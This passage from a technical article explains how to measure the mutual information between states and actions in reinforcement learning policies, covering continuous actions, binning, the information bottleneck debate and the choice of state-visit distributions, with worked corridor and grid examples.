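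The displayed stimulus also leaves out which side gave more water. One side gave twice as much as the other, and the better side switched without warning after 50 to 350 trials. The mice tracked these switches through their past rewards and leaned toward the side with more water when the pattern was faint. A policy estimated over a whole session merges the trials before and after a switch, so it can lose information, as any merging can.

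The choice of state matters even more for the dopamine result. In the invented example, a correct choice has a policy cost of log₂(0.95/0.5) = 0.93 bits for a strong pattern and log₂(0.6/0.5) = 0.26 bits for a faint one. If the percept is the state, every choice has a policy cost of exactly 1 bit, so dopamine cannot correlate with policy cost.

Confidence could also help explain the lower responses. In Lak and colleagues' model, a mouse that perceives a strong pattern is more confident of being right, so the water surprises it less and the dopamine response is smaller. Gershman and Lak controlled for the average reward of the chosen action given the stimulus. But a correct answer earned water whether the pattern was faint or strong, so apart from some smoothing between neighbouring contrasts, that average would not reflect the mouse's confidence. Part of the effect they attribute to policy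 cost could therefore come from confidence. Testing this would require a regression that includes both policy cost and an estimate of confidence on each trial.

### Separate penalties for perception and action

A single figure for the whole path cannot show where information is lost, which is one reason to set separate information limits for perception and action. *Bounded Rationality, Abstraction, and Hierarchical Decision-Making* (Genewein, Leibfried and colleagues, 2015) penalizes each bit used to form a percept at one rate and each bit used to choose an action from it at another. In the paper's simulation, an animal meets others of nine sizes. It can hunt the small and medium ones, ideally in different ways, and must flee from the large ones.

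When Genewein and colleagues set a low penalty on information at both stages, the best percept distinguished individual small animals but grouped the large ones together, since the right response to all the large ones was to flee. When they raised the penalty at the action stage, the best percept stopped separating small from medium animals, because treating them differently was no longer worth the penalty. When they raised the penalty at the perception stage instead, the percept mainly separated large animals from the rest.

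*Disentangling representation and policy complexity in reinforcement learning* (2026), a master's thesis from Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, applies separate penalties to an agent's representation and its policy. An encoder turns the raw observation O into one of a set of discrete codes Z, and the policy picks an action A based on the code. Training subtracts β₁ I(O;Z) and β₂ I(Z;A) from the reward. The experiments tested 81 combinations of the two coefficients in each of two small navigation tasks, an open room and a corridor divided into zones. Performance suffered mainly when either coefficient was 1 or more.

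A single penalty on I(O;A) would have hidden how the two penalties interacted. A strong penalty on the encoder could reduce the policy's information by destroying the signal that the policy relied on, while a strong penalty on the policy could increase the encoder's information. The second effect is the opposite of what happened in the hunting simulation, where a stronger penalty on action led to a coarser percept. However, the simulation solved for the best trade-off, which agents that learn by trial need not find. The thesis concludes that the two penalties provide independent control over the two stages. A researcher can set the coefficients independently, but the resulting amounts of information still depend on each other.

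I(O;Z) and I(Z;A) are each an upper limit on I(O;A), but they don't add up to it. Suppose a robot has a perfect sensor, but its encoder garbles the reading 10% of the time and its policy always follows the code. Then I(O;Z) is 0.531 bits, I(Z;A) is 1 bit, and I(O;A) is 0.531 bits.

### When the options themselves are uncertain

*Inattention to States and Characteristics* (Engh, 2026) uses an example of choosing health insurance to show how the state variable can limit what a model can express. A consumer chooses between two contracts, numbered 1 and 2. One has high coverage and the other low, but the consumer doesn't know which is which. The consumer is equally likely to turn out to be high-risk or low-risk, and high coverage is right only for high risk. Suppose the consumer picks the right contract 90% of the time, whatever the risk and the numbering.

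| State variable | Information about the contract's number | Information about the chosen coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Risk | 0 bits | 0.531 bits |
| Which contract has high coverage | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Both | 0.531 bits | 0.531 bits |

The left-hand column has the same structure as the robot that turns toward red objects and away from blue ones, where neither feature was informative without the other. In the right-hand column, the measured information also depends on how the action is described. The consumer's risk gives no information about whether they choose contract 1 or 2, but 0.531 bits about how much coverage they choose.

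In the rational inattention model with Shannon costs, the action is normally the contract's number and the state is everything the consumer is unsure about. This consumer acquires 0.531 bits, and so does another consumer who already knows their risk and only has to find out which contract is which. Engh points out that the model treats the two identically, although only the first needs information about their own health.

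Engh's alternative relates the consumer's risk to the coverage they choose. The cost is

λ I(coverage; risk) + αλ D(P‖φ)

Here P is how often the consumer chooses each level of coverage, φ is how common each level is on the market, λ is the penalty per unit of information, and α sets the weight of the second term, which penalizes the consumer for choosing some kinds of contract more often than chance would. When α is strictly between 0 and 1, the model makes a single prediction about behaviour, which the standard model does not always do. It also predicts that people will sometimes choose a bad kind of contract as long as it is on the market.

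The distinction matters in practice because someone who misjudges their future medical costs needs a better forecast, while someone who misreads the contracts needs clearer contracts.

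## Continuous states and actions

In most of the examples so far, the state and the action each took a handful of values. Positions, speeds and steering angles vary continuously, and two recorded values may never be exactly equal. The sums in the earlier formulas then no longer apply, so it is tempting to conclude that state–action information is undefined for continuous states. In fact it always has a value, although the value can be infinite. Whether it is finite depends mainly on the actions and on the noise in the policy:

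| Actions | Policy | I(S;A) |
|---|---|---|
| Finitely many | Any | At most log₂ of the number of actions |
| Continuous | Random, with a probability density around each choice | Usually finite |
| Continuous | Deterministic, with actions that vary continuously | Infinite |

### A definition that covers every case

If the possible states and actions are each divided into finitely many cells, the ordinary formula gives the mutual information between state cell and action cell. I(S;A) is the supremum of these values over all such partitions, meaning the smallest number that none of them exceeds. *The problem of infinite information flow* (Bian and Bollt, 2025) defines the Kullback–Leibler divergence in the same way. Mutual information is the divergence of the actual joint distribution of S and A from the one they would have if they were independent.

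Sorting continuous states and actions into cells merges the values within each cell, so the measured information never exceeds I(S;A), and dividing the cells further never lowers it. As the cells shrink, the measured information approaches I(S;A), or rises without limit if I(S;A) is infinite.

Mutual information defined this way does not depend on the units of either variable. Recording a steering angle in degrees instead of radians only renames the cells. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017), in *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, state more generally that mutual information stays the same under any invertible relabelling of either variable.

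Differential entropy, h(A) = −∫ p(a) log₂ p(a) da, where p is the probability density, is the usual continuous counterpart of H(A), but it depends on the units of A. For a position spread evenly over one metre, h(A) is 0 bits when position is measured in metres, 6.64 bits in centimetres and −9.97 bits in kilometres. The formula I(S;A) = h(A) − h(A|S) still holds when both terms are finite, because a change of units adds the same amount to each.

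The choice of variable for a continuous action can affect training as well as measurement. *Reinforcement Learning with Simple Sequence Priors* (Saanum, Éltető and colleagues, 2023) trained agents to control simulated bodies with actions between −1 and 1. The agents draw an unbounded value u and squash it into that range with a = tanh(u). The log-density of a is therefore the log-density of u minus Σᵢ log(1 − tanh²(uᵢ)), with one term for each motor. The same correction applies to a baseline that ignores the state, so it cancels from the log-ratio of policy to baseline, but not from log π(a|s) alone. A penalty on the log-ratio is thus the same for u and a, while a penalty on the policy's differential entropy depends on which of the two is used.

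### Finitely many actions

The limit of log₂ of the number of actions holds for camera images and exact positions as much as for a four-row table.

Suppose an object lies at a position s between 0 (far left) and 1 (far right), with all positions equally likely, and the robot turns right with probability s. It turns right half of the time, so H(A) is 1 bit. The conditional entropy H(A|S) is the average of the binary entropy h(s) over all positions, ∫₀¹ h(s) ds = 1/(2 ln 2) = 0.721 bits. Therefore I(S;A) = 1 − 0.721 = 0.279 bits, calculated without dividing the positions into bins.

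The information is difficult to measure when the analyst doesn't know the policy and has only a record of states and actions. If the object is never in exactly the same place twice, simple counting gives 1 bit for a robot that tosses a fair coin, although the true value is 0. Counting also gave 1 bit when the analyst numbered the encounters.

Grouping nearby positions into cells reduces the error. With two encounters per cell, the two tosses agree half of the time and the cell looks deterministic. The rest of the time the cell looks perfectly random, so the estimate of H(A|S) averages 0.5 bits. For a long record, the expected readings are:

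| Encounters per cell | Reading for the fair-coin policy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 bit |
| 2 | 0.50 bits |
| 4 | 0.22 bits |
| 10 | 0.08 bits |
| 100 | 0.007 bits |

Larger cells also hide real differences in behaviour. For the robot that turns right with probability s, two cells would keep 0.189 of the 0.279 bits and ten would keep 0.273. Ten cells are a good choice with 1,000 encounters, because they lose about 0.006 bits and counting error adds roughly the same amount.

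Researchers who have the trained network can compute π(a|s) at each recorded state instead of counting. They average these probabilities to get m(a), then average the divergence of π(a|s) from m(a) over the states. For the fair-coin policy, the estimate is exactly 0 even if no state repeats. The estimate tends to be slightly low because m(a) is the baseline that gives the smallest average divergence over the sampled states. It also cannot exceed log₂ of the number of sampled states.

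### Continuous actions with noise

Many controllers for continuous actions compute a target and add random noise. A simple one is a = Ks + noise, where K is a fixed gain and the noise is normally distributed with standard deviation σ. Suppose the state is also normally distributed. A normal distribution with variance v has differential entropy ½ log₂(2πev). Once s is known, the variance of the action is σ². Overall it is K²Var(s) + σ². Subtracting the two entropies gives

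I(S;A) = ½ log₂(1 + K²Var(s)/σ²)

| K | Var(s) | σ | I(S;A) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 3.33 bits |
| 1 | 1 | 0.01 | 6.64 bits |
| 1 | 4 | 0.1 | 4.32 bits |

Cutting the noise to a tenth adds about 3.3 bits. The last row uses the same controller as the first, but the states are twice as spread out, which alone adds one bit.

Changing the unit of the action multiplies K and σ by the same factor, so the information doesn't change. If the states have the same variance but aren't normally distributed, the information is lower than the formula gives. With this kind of noise, the information is therefore finite whenever the states have finite variance.

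The first table includes the word "usually" because some policies have noise that shrinks toward zero near certain states. For example, if s is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the noise has standard deviation e^(−1/s), the noise shrinks so fast as s approaches zero that I(S;A) is infinite, even though every state has a proper density of actions.

The noise also has to be continuous. In *Information Plane Analysis for Dropout Neural Networks*, Adilova, Geiger and Fischer (2023) study dropout, which randomly disturbs the values inside a network during training. They prove that the basic form, which switches individual neurons off at random, leaves the information between a continuous input and the network's inner values infinite unless the switching blocks the signal altogether. Multiplying the values by continuously distributed noise makes the information finite under mild conditions. Similarly,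 a controller that sets a = s but takes a uniformly random action 5% of the time still has infinite state–action information, because the other 95% of its actions equal the state exactly.

Researchers often train such controllers with noise and switch the noise off for evaluation. This raises the information between states and actions for the controller in the first row from 3.33 bits to infinity, so researchers have to say whether their figure is for the controller with or without noise.

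### Deterministic policies with continuous actions

If the policy is a = s and the states are spread evenly between 0 and 1, sorting the actions into k equal bins puts the same share of actions in each bin, and the state determines the bin. The measured information is therefore log₂ k bits, which depends only on the number of bins: 3.32 bits with 10 bins, 6.64 with 100 and 19.93 with a million.

Repeating the measurement with narrower bins exposes the problem. The next table compares two controllers with K = 1 and normally distributed states of variance 1, with only the actions binned:

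| Bin width | No noise | Noise with σ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.10 bits | 1.85 bits |
| 0.1 | 5.37 bits | 3.27 bits |
| 0.01 | 8.69 bits | 3.33 bits |
| 0.001 | 12.01 bits | 3.33 bits |

The measured information levels off once the bins are much narrower than the noise. If there is no noise, it grows without limit, by about 3.3 bits for every tenfold cut in bin width.

Bian and Bollt prove the general result for any variable that is a deterministic function of another. If the output is constant, the information is zero. If the output has a positive probability of falling in a range where no single value has any probability of its own, the information is infinite. Their main concern is transfer entropy, which measures how much one time series helps to predict another. In deterministic systems with continuous values it is typically either zero or infinite, so it can show that one series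 influences another but not how strongly. (Outputs with only finitely many values escape this, and their information is the ordinary entropy.)

An infinite value doesn't always matter much in practice. Suppose a motor runs at full power forwards 49.5% of the time, at full power backwards 49.5% of the time, and at levels spread evenly between those extremes for the remaining 1%. That 1% makes the information between states and actions infinite. But with one bin for each extreme and 100 bins between them, the measured information is 1.14 bits, and with a million bins between them it is 1.27 bits. An analyst could fairly say this policy carries a little over 1 bit at any resolution a real motor could have.

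Bian and Bollt also looked for a finite measure that would still separate strong dependence from weak. They used the functions a = d·s mod 1, which sweep through the whole range of outputs d times as the input crosses its range once. The larger d is, the harder it is to predict the action from a rough knowledge of the state. Adding uniform noise of width ε to the output did not help, because the measured information was log₂(1/ε) bits whatever the value of d. Sorting both variables into k equal bins gave log₂ k − log₂ d bits. For 100 bins, that is 5.64 bits when d is 2 and 3.32 bits when d is 10. They proved this formula for evenly spread inputs and proposed a more general one, which their simulations support.

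Binning both variables therefore gives a usable comparison, but the scores don't fit the name "policy complexity" because a policy that swings back and forth more often scores lower. Once d reaches k, the score is 0 bits even though the state still determines the action exactly. If the analyst bins only the actions and leaves the states exact, the score is log₂ k for every d. Anyone reporting a score therefore has to specify whether the states were exact or binned.

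### The same dispute about neural networks

Neural network researchers argued over this problem for years. Each layer's output is a deterministic function of the network's input, just as a deterministic policy's action is a function of the state.

Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby trained small networks to sort 4,096 input patterns into two classes. They divided each neuron's output into 30 equal bins and tracked the information between the input and each layer. This information rose at first, then fell slowly through most of training. They called the fall compression, attributed it to the randomness of the training method, and believed it was largely responsible for the networks' success on new data.

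Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2019), in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*, reproduced the result and then changed one component at a time. The original neurons used tanh, which flattens out at −1 and 1. When they replaced it with ReLU, which sets negative values to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, the compression disappeared from the ReLU layers. They attributed the compression in tanh layers to the weights growing during training, which pushes the neurons toward the two extremes, where the outputs pile up in the outermost bins. When they placed more bins near the extremes, most tanh layers no longer compressed either. When they binned at the computer's full precision, the measured information in most layers stayed at 12 bits, the base-2 logarithm of the 4,096 patterns, for nearly all of training.

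They also tested the two explanations that Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby had offered. Networks trained without random sampling of the data compressed about as much, and some networks generalised well without compressing.

One of their examples shows how arbitrary the figures can be. A tiny network multiplies its input by one weight and the result by a second. Dividing the first weight by ten and multiplying the second by ten leaves the network's output the same for every input. Suppose the input has variance 1 and the analyst adds noise with σ = 0.1 to the middle value to get a finite figure. The Gaussian formula then gives 3.33 bits if the first weight is 1 and 0.5 bits if it is 0.1. This difference comes from the analysis, because the network itself does not have the added noise.

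In *Learning Representations for Neural Network-Based Classification Using the Information Bottleneck Principle*, Amjad and Geiger (2018) proved that if the input has a continuous part and the neurons use tanh or certain similar functions, the information between the input and each later layer is infinite for almost every setting of the weights. The theorem includes the output layer, so it covers a deterministic policy network that turns continuous observations into motor commands through tanh neurons. Amjad and Geiger concluded that an estimate from data then reflects the estimator and the dataset more than the true value. The information is finite when the network outputs one of finitely many classes, as it is for a policy with finitely many actions.

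Geiger (2020), in *On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers*, tabulated 20 lines of work, of which six had found compression, five had not, and nine had mixed results. Geiger argued that many of these conflicts were not real, because different estimators measure different things even when the axes of the graphs have the same labels. Falling estimates often meant that the layer's values had moved closer together relative to the bins, which can be worth knowing but is a change in distances rather than in information.

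### Making the resolution part of the system

One remedy is to study networks that actually have limited resolution. Lorenzen, Igel and Nielsen (2021), in *Information Bottleneck*, trained networks that round each neuron's output to one of 256 values before passing it on. This makes the information finite, and they could compute it exactly for their dataset.

On the original task, the output layer compressed in every experiment. Of the hidden layers, those between input and output, only the last compressed with tanh neurons, and none did with ReLU neurons. Lorenzen and colleagues found some compression with no measurement error, so *A Generalized Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning* (2025) seems too sweeping when it attributes the compression in tanh networks to randomness that the measurement injected. They did not settle whether compression is common, and in larger networks nearly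 every layer stayed at the maximum.

Their experiments also give a reason to distrust coarse bins. Networks that rounded to only 16 values produced graphs much like those from binning, but they fitted the data worse. Fitting the data well apparently required distinctions that coarse binning throws away.

In *Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks*, Nothnagel and Geiger (2026) trained 375 networks whose hidden neurons of interest output only 0 or 1. In a large majority of experiments, the information fell by at least a quarter from its peak. Lower information did not consistently go with better accuracy on held-out data, and the relationship varied with the task, the network's design and the training settings.

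They also measured how much data such estimates need. In a test on 1,000 random binary vectors, the entropy estimated by simple counting began to fall below the true value at about seven or eight dimensions, then leveled off near log₂ 1,000, or 9.97 bits. By their rule of thumb, 10,000 samples are enough for about 1,000 possible values. A robot with six motors and only ten bins per motor has a million possible actions, so 10,000 samples would be far too few if the robot used most of those million actions.

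Policies often have a natural resolution too. If a motor accepts 8-bit commands, it has 256 possible actions, and the state can carry at most 8 bits of information about the action. The finite formula can then be used with each command as a bin. 32-bit numbers also have finitely many values, but these are so closely spaced that the measured information would mostly reflect the number of recorded states.

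Physical noise is another natural limit. If a motor's movement varies around the command with a standard deviation of 0.1, the analyst can treat the actual movement as the action and use 0.1 as the noise level in the Gaussian formula. The movement then carries 3.33 bits about the state, even though the command may carry infinite information. Noise that the analyst adds only to make the answer finite is no better than an arbitrary bin width, and the report should describe it the same way.

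### Action entropy in simulated bodies

Saanum and colleagues wanted to know how much reward their agents earned per bit of information about the state in eight tasks, including walking, swimming and balancing. To approximate I(S;A), they switched off the policies' noise, ran each agent for 50 episodes, sorted its actions into bins and computed the entropy of the bin frequencies. The number of bins was 100 times the size of the action space.

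This is correct for the binned actions, because the policies were deterministic. The unbinned actions can vary continuously, and where they do, the true information is infinite. The denominator is therefore the action entropy at the resolution the researchers chose, and finer bins would generally have raised it.

By this measure, SPAC was the most efficient agent in five of the eight tasks, and LZ-SAC was the most efficient in the other three. SPAC gets extra reward when a second network can predict its next action from its previous ones. LZ-SAC gets extra reward for action sequences that a file-compression program can shorten. SPAC often held some motors at a constant value and flipped others between two extremes. Both behaviors lower the action entropy. A motor that flips between two extremes contributes at most 1 bit, however complex the rule for flipping it is. The result is therefore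 good evidence that SPAC earned its reward with a narrower range of actions, but weaker evidence that its choices depended on fewer features of the situation.

Saanum and colleagues also tested the agents with their noise switched on. They drew 1,000 actions from the policy at every state, estimated H(A|S) from the binned draws, and subtracted it from the action entropy. The difference measures the information between the state and the binned action for the noisy policy. LZ-SAC now had the highest reward per bit in most tasks, so the ranking depended in part on whether the noise was on.

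The length of the record also limited the entropy estimate. Episodes lasted 1,000 steps, but the agents repeated each action for two to eight steps, so 50 episodes contained between 6,250 and 25,000 separate choices. Whatever the bins, the estimate could not have exceeded 12.6 bits with 6,250 choices or 14.6 bits with 25,000.

### What to report

The rule is to report, next to the number of bits, whatever keeps the number finite.

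- If there are finitely many actions, give their number, and say whether the action probabilities came from the policy itself or from counts. For counts, give the typical number of encounters per state or cell.
- If the actions are continuous and noisy, give the size of the noise in the units of the action, and say whether it belongs to the policy, the motor or only the analysis. Give the spread of the states as well.
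- If the actions are continuous and the policy is deterministic, say that the true value is infinite. Then give the reading with its bin width, the number of recorded actions and the treatment of the states, and repeat it at a second bin width.

For the policy a = s with states spread evenly between 0 and 1, the entry would read, "The information is infinite when the actions are not binned, 3.32 bits with the actions in 10 equal bins, and 6.64 bits with 100 bins. These values were calculated from the formula with exact states."

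## Choosing the distribution of visited states

For a fixed policy and state description, I(S;A) still depends on the weights d(s), which researchers set in at least six ways. To define them, let ν₀(s) be the probability that a run starts in state s, and νₜ(s) the probability that the agent is in state s after t moves.

| Distribution | Weight of state s | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 1/N, for N listed states | How much do actions differ across the list of states? |
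| Fixed reference | r(s), chosen in advance | How much do actions differ across an agreed set of situations? |
| Long-run stationary | μ(s), where μ(s′) = Σₛ μ(s) P(s′ given s) | How much do actions depend on the state if the agent runs forever? |
| Discounted occupancy | (1 − γ) Σₜ γᵗ νₜ(s) | How much do they depend on it if early decisions count for more? |
| Live distribution | Σₜ νₜ(s) / L, without the end state | How much do they depend on it at a typical decision? |
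| Replay memory | Share of stored steps in state s | How much do they depend on it across past experience? |

P(s′ given s) is the chance that the agent's next state is s′ when it follows its policy from s. Reinforcement learning uses the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, to make later rewards count for less. L is the average number of decisions in a run.

### One policy in a corridor

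A corridor has five cells, and the goal is cell 4. The agent moves right in cells 1, 2 and 3 and left in cell 5. Each run starts in one of these four cells with equal probability and ends at the goal.

The policy is deterministic, so I(S;A) equals the action entropy. The agent moves left only in cell 5, so this entropy is h(w), where w is the weight on cell 5.

| Distribution | Weight on cell 5 | I(S;A) |
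|---|---|---|
| Uniform over the four non-goal cells | 0.250 | 0.811 bits |
| Fixed reference with 10% on cell 5 | 0.100 | 0.469 bits |
| Long-run stationary | 0 | 0 bits |
| Discounted occupancy, γ = 0.9, goal left out | 0.151 | 0.613 bits |
| Live distribution | 0.143 | 0.592 bits |
| Replay memory filled by a random agent | 0.067 | 0.353 bits |

The live figure comes from counting decisions. Runs from cells 1, 2 and 3 take three, two and one moves to the right, and a run from cell 5 takes one move to the left. One of the seven decisions is therefore a move to the left, which gives h(1/7) = 0.592.

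With discounting, the first decision of a run counts as 1, the second as 0.9 and the third as 0.81. The moves to the right then add up to 5.61 and the move to the left still counts as 1, so w is 1/6.61.

In the long run every agent is at the goal, so the stationary distribution puts all its weight on that state. Since the state never varies under this distribution, the measured information between states and actions is 0.

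The last row is for a memory filled by an untrained agent that moved left or right at random and stayed put whenever it hit a wall. Such an agent is in cell 5 for one step in 15.

If the agent always starts in cell 1, it never sees cell 5 and always moves right. The live, discounted and stationary figures are then all 0, while the uniform figure remains 0.811. (Taking the maximum over all possible weights avoids the choice, but that measures what the policy could show rather than what it does show.)

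### Uniform and fixed weights

With uniform weights, the analyst needs only the policy table and no record of behaviour, but the result depends on how the analyst lists the states. Suppose cell 5 contains a lamp that is on half of the time, and the analyst splits the cell into two states, "cell 5, lamp on" and "cell 5, lamp off". The agent ignores the lamp, so the measured information stays at 0.811 bits if the two new states share the old weight of 1/4. But if the analyst gives all five states a weight of 1/5, the agent appears to move left 40% of the time and the measured information rises to 0.971 bits.

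Uniform weights also count states the agent rarely visits. In *Look-Ahead Relevant Information*, van Dijk and Polani (2011) measured how much this matters in a grid of 680 cells. A simulated agent jumped from the west shore to the east shore along strips of land or rows of lily pads. The agent lost 1 point for each jump, or 10 if it landed in the water. Jumps from the lily pads went astray half the time, so the agent had to choose them carefully, while on land several moves were often equally good.

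The best-performing policy found with uniform weights had 0.86 bits of state–action information under those weights and 1.07 bits under its own visits. Its measured performance also changed, from −21.12 to −19 points. Uniform weights understated the information here but overstated it in the corridor, so the uniform figure can't be used as an upper or lower limit on the figure for actual behaviour.

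A fixed reference distribution gives several policies the same test. It might come from a standard set of test scenes or from the recorded visits of one chosen agent, but it may include situations that never arise. Leibfried and Grau-Moya call a fixed distribution "non-sensible" for robots in the physics simulator Mujoco because of the problem of admissible states. A list of joint angles and speeds can easily include combinations that the robot's body could never reach.

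### Stationary and discounted visits

*Soft Q-Learning with Mutual-Information Regularization* (Grau-Moya, Leibfried and Vrancx, 2019) defines the stationary distribution as the limit of the state probabilities after many steps, and assumes that this limit exists and does not depend on the starting state. This assumption suits an agent with no natural stopping point, such as a thermostat. It fails for tasks with several end states, because where the agent finishes can depend on where it began.

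When a task has a goal, the measured information depends on what happens after the agent reaches it. If the corridor agent stays at the goal, the information under the stationary distribution is 0 bits. If it immediately restarts from a random non-goal cell each time it arrives, it keeps making the same seven kinds of decision, and the information is 0.592 bits, the same as under the live distribution. Grau-Moya and colleagues restarted their grid-world agents at random positions in this way.

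Discounted occupancy matches the way many learning algorithms count reward. It also describes an agent whose run has a probability of 1 − γ of being cut off after each step. The choice of γ matters:

| γ, with the goal left out | I(S;A) in the corridor |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.811 bits |
| 0.5 | 0.702 bits |
| 0.9 | 0.613 bits |
| Approaching 1 | 0.592 bits |

At γ = 0 only the first decision counts, so the weights are those of the starting cells. As γ approaches 1, the decisions approach equal weight and the weights of the cells approach those of the live distribution. In long tasks, a moderate discount can leave most of an agent's decisions with very little weight. With γ = 0.9, the fiftieth decision has about half a percent of the weight of the first.

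If the goal is included, it has 83% of the weight at γ = 0.9. The measured information then depends heavily on the action the policy table lists for the goal, even though that action has no effect. It is 0.169 bits if the listed action is "right", 0.585 bits if it is "left", and 0.748 bits if it is a separate action called "stay". All three values fall to 0 as γ approaches 1.

### The live distribution

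Archer, Catenacci Volpi and colleagues (2021), in *A space of goals*, use the live distribution to study how much information an agent needs to travel between places. They wanted weights that reflect the agent's actual behaviour. Uniform weights don't, because the agent visits some cells, especially those near the goal, much more often than others. The ordinary stationary distribution doesn't either, because it puts nearly all its weight on the goal. They also rejected discounting because they wanted early and late decisions to count equally.

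The paper describes the live distribution as the chance of finding the agent in a given state at a random time before it reaches the goal. That random time can be chosen in two ways. Pooling the decisions from all runs and picking one at random gives the corridor figure of 0.592 bits. Picking a run at random and then one of its decisions gives short runs as much weight as long ones. This raises the figure to 0.811 bits, because a quarter of the corridor runs consist of a single move to the left.

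The formula in the supplement to *A space of goals* and the published results both correspond to picking a run first. In one example, the goal lies between the centre and the lower right corner of a 5 × 5 grid. Archer and colleagues report 3.22 bits for the single move up from the cell below the goal and 1.35 bits for the single move down from the cell above it. For an agent that takes shortest routes, giving each run equal weight reproduces both figures, while pooling the decisions would give 3.81 and 1.22 bits. Reports of a live figure should therefore state whether long runs get more weight.

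Either version still depends on where runs begin. Archer and colleagues choose the starting cell uniformly at random from all cells except the goal. This is a neutral choice for studying travel between any two places, but it would be wrong for a robot that always leaves from the same charging station.

### Replay memories and stored data

A replay memory is readily available and includes only states that some version of the agent has reached. Its steps come from different stages of training, so it also reflects old behaviour. If half of the corridor memory comes from the random agent and half from the finished one, the measured information between the finished policy's states and actions is 0.484 bits over the stored states, compared with 0.592 bits over the states it visits itself.

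That calculation uses the action the finished policy would take in each stored state. Using the stored actions instead gives a lower figure, 0.123 bits, because half of those actions were random. This figure describes the mixture of agents that produced the record.

Sometimes researchers want to measure the mixture itself. *Mutual Information Regularized Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) studies agents that learn from a fixed dataset collected by another policy. The method estimates the mutual information between states and actions in the dataset and uses it to guide learning, so that the new policy recovers some of the old one's dependence on the state. High mutual information in the dataset does not show that the new policy has equally high mutual information over the states it visits.

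### Earlier measures and their baselines

The weights also set the baseline, so Archer and colleagues compare several earlier measures of information in a sequence of decisions by their baselines, which they call priors.

Tishby and Polani's *Information Theory of Decisions and Actions* introduced information-to-go, which adds up the information in a whole future sequence of the agent's choices and the environment's responses. In Archer and colleagues' account, its baseline weights all states equally. It also takes the first action as given, so it leaves out the information in that choice.

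Control information, introduced by Rubin and colleagues, counts only the agent's choices and compares them with a fixed baseline in which every action is equally likely. The drawback is that it increases even when the agent avoids actions that are never useful. If the goal is always to the north or east, never going south or west still adds to the agent's control information.

*Hierarchical State Abstractions for Decision-Making Problems with Computational Constraints* (Larsson, Braun and Tsiotras, 2017) removes this penalty by using the baseline that gives the lowest average cost. Archer and colleagues call the result discounted information because later decisions count for less. But the average used to choose the baseline is taken over a fixed distribution of states, which may not match how often the agent visits each state.

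Mutual-information regularisation (Grau-Moya and colleagues) takes its baseline from the agent's own discounted visits to states. Decision Information (Archer and colleagues) takes its baseline from the live distribution, leaves out the environment's responses and does not discount.

In the corridor, the average divergence depends on the baseline even when the average is always taken over the same seven pooled decisions. It is 1 bit when the baseline gives left and right equal probability, 0.641 bits when the baseline is the action frequencies under uniform state weights, and 0.592 bits when it is the true action frequencies over the seven decisions. Only the last value is I(S;A) for the agent's visits. Any other baseline q raises the average by D(m‖q), where m is the true action frequencies.

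### Totals over a journey

Decision Information adds up the log-ratio of policy to baseline for every decision between a starting cell and the goal. In the corridor, with pooled decisions, a run from cell 1 totals 0.667 bits over three moves, and a run from cell 5 totals 2.807 bits in one move. The average over the four starts is 1.035 bits per run. Dividing by the average run length of 1.75 moves recovers the 0.592 bits per decision.

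In a 5 × 5 grid with moves up, down, left and right, Archer and colleagues found that travelling from a corner to the centre took 5.42 bits, while travelling from the centre to that corner took 1.42 bits. These are totals for four-move journeys, so the averages are about 1.35 and 0.35 bits per move. The totals are not comparable with per-decision figures, which cannot exceed 2 bits when there are four actions.

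These totals can be checked by hand. The penalty on information was weak in these simulations, so the agents almost always took a shortest route. Six shortest routes, each four moves long, connect the corner and the centre, and an agent that stays as close to its baseline as possible uses them equally often. When the goal is the centre, runs from all over the grid make all four moves equally common. Four moves drawn at random with these frequencies form one of the six routes with probability 6/256, which gives a total of log₂(256/6) = 5.42 bits. When the goal is the corner, only two directions are useful, so the probability is 6/16 and the total is log₂(16/6) = 1.42 bits.

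Archer and colleagues attribute the difference to the walls, which make it easier to stop at a corner because the agent can't overshoot it. That matters for agents with a strong information penalty, which make more wrong moves. The baseline accounts for the whole 4-bit difference between these two figures, one bit for each move. If every run to the centre began in that same corner, the agent would use only two directions, and the measured information for this journey would also be 1.42 bits, even though the agent's choices along the way would be the same.

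When the decisions from every start are pooled, the state–action information of these shortest-route policies is 1.55 bits per move for the central goal and 0.49 bits for the corner goal. Neither journey alone gives its policy's average.

### Why an agent's own visits complicate training

Measuring I(S;A) for a finished policy over the states it visits is straightforward, because one can run the policy and record those states. Training a policy with a penalty on I(S;A) is harder because each change to the policy also changes the distribution of states it visits.

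Suppose the corridor agent now moves left in cell 5 only half of the time, and otherwise bumps into the wall and stays there. With the old pooled weights, I(S;A) falls from 0.592 to 0.228 bits. But the agent takes two steps on average to leave cell 5, so that cell's weight rises from 1/7 to 1/4, and the correct value is 0.294 bits. An algorithm that keeps the old weights would overestimate the reduction in I(S;A).

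Leibfried and Grau-Moya note that the distribution of states depends on the policy, whereas in a one-off decision it is given. In their objective, the policy affects the rewards, the action marginal and the state visits that determine both averages. They therefore follow an earlier suggestion and compute the marginal from a distribution p(s) that does not depend on the policy. They leave open how to make p(s) consistent with how the agent moves between states.

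For a given estimate V of future reward, they then alternate two steps:

m(a) = Σₛ p(s) π(a|s)

π(a|s) ∝ m(a) exp(β[R(s,a) + γ E V(s′)])

The first step updates the baseline. The second step raises the probability of actions that are common overall or have high expected reward. R(s,a) is the immediate reward, and E V(s′) is the expected future reward from the next state. A larger β weakens the information penalty. Leibfried and Grau-Moya prove that these steps converge to the best policy for the given V, and that the error shrinks at least as fast as one over the number of rounds.

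Even with the substitution, the algorithm can't improve the policy in each state separately, as ordinary methods do, because the marginal combines the policy in all states. The usual proof that repeated updates of V converge to a single answer therefore doesn't directly apply, though the method did converge in grid worlds.

Still and Precup, in *An information-theoretic approach to curiosity-driven reinforcement learning*, define the information under the policy's stationary distribution and face the same problem. They solve it by changing the policy at a single time step and leaving it unchanged at all others. Earlier decisions have already determined the distribution of states at that step, so it stays fixed while the algorithm chooses the new action probabilities. The drawback is that the measured information then applies only to that time step. In the corridor, it is 0.811 bits at the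 first move and 0 afterwards, because every agent still on its way is then moving right.

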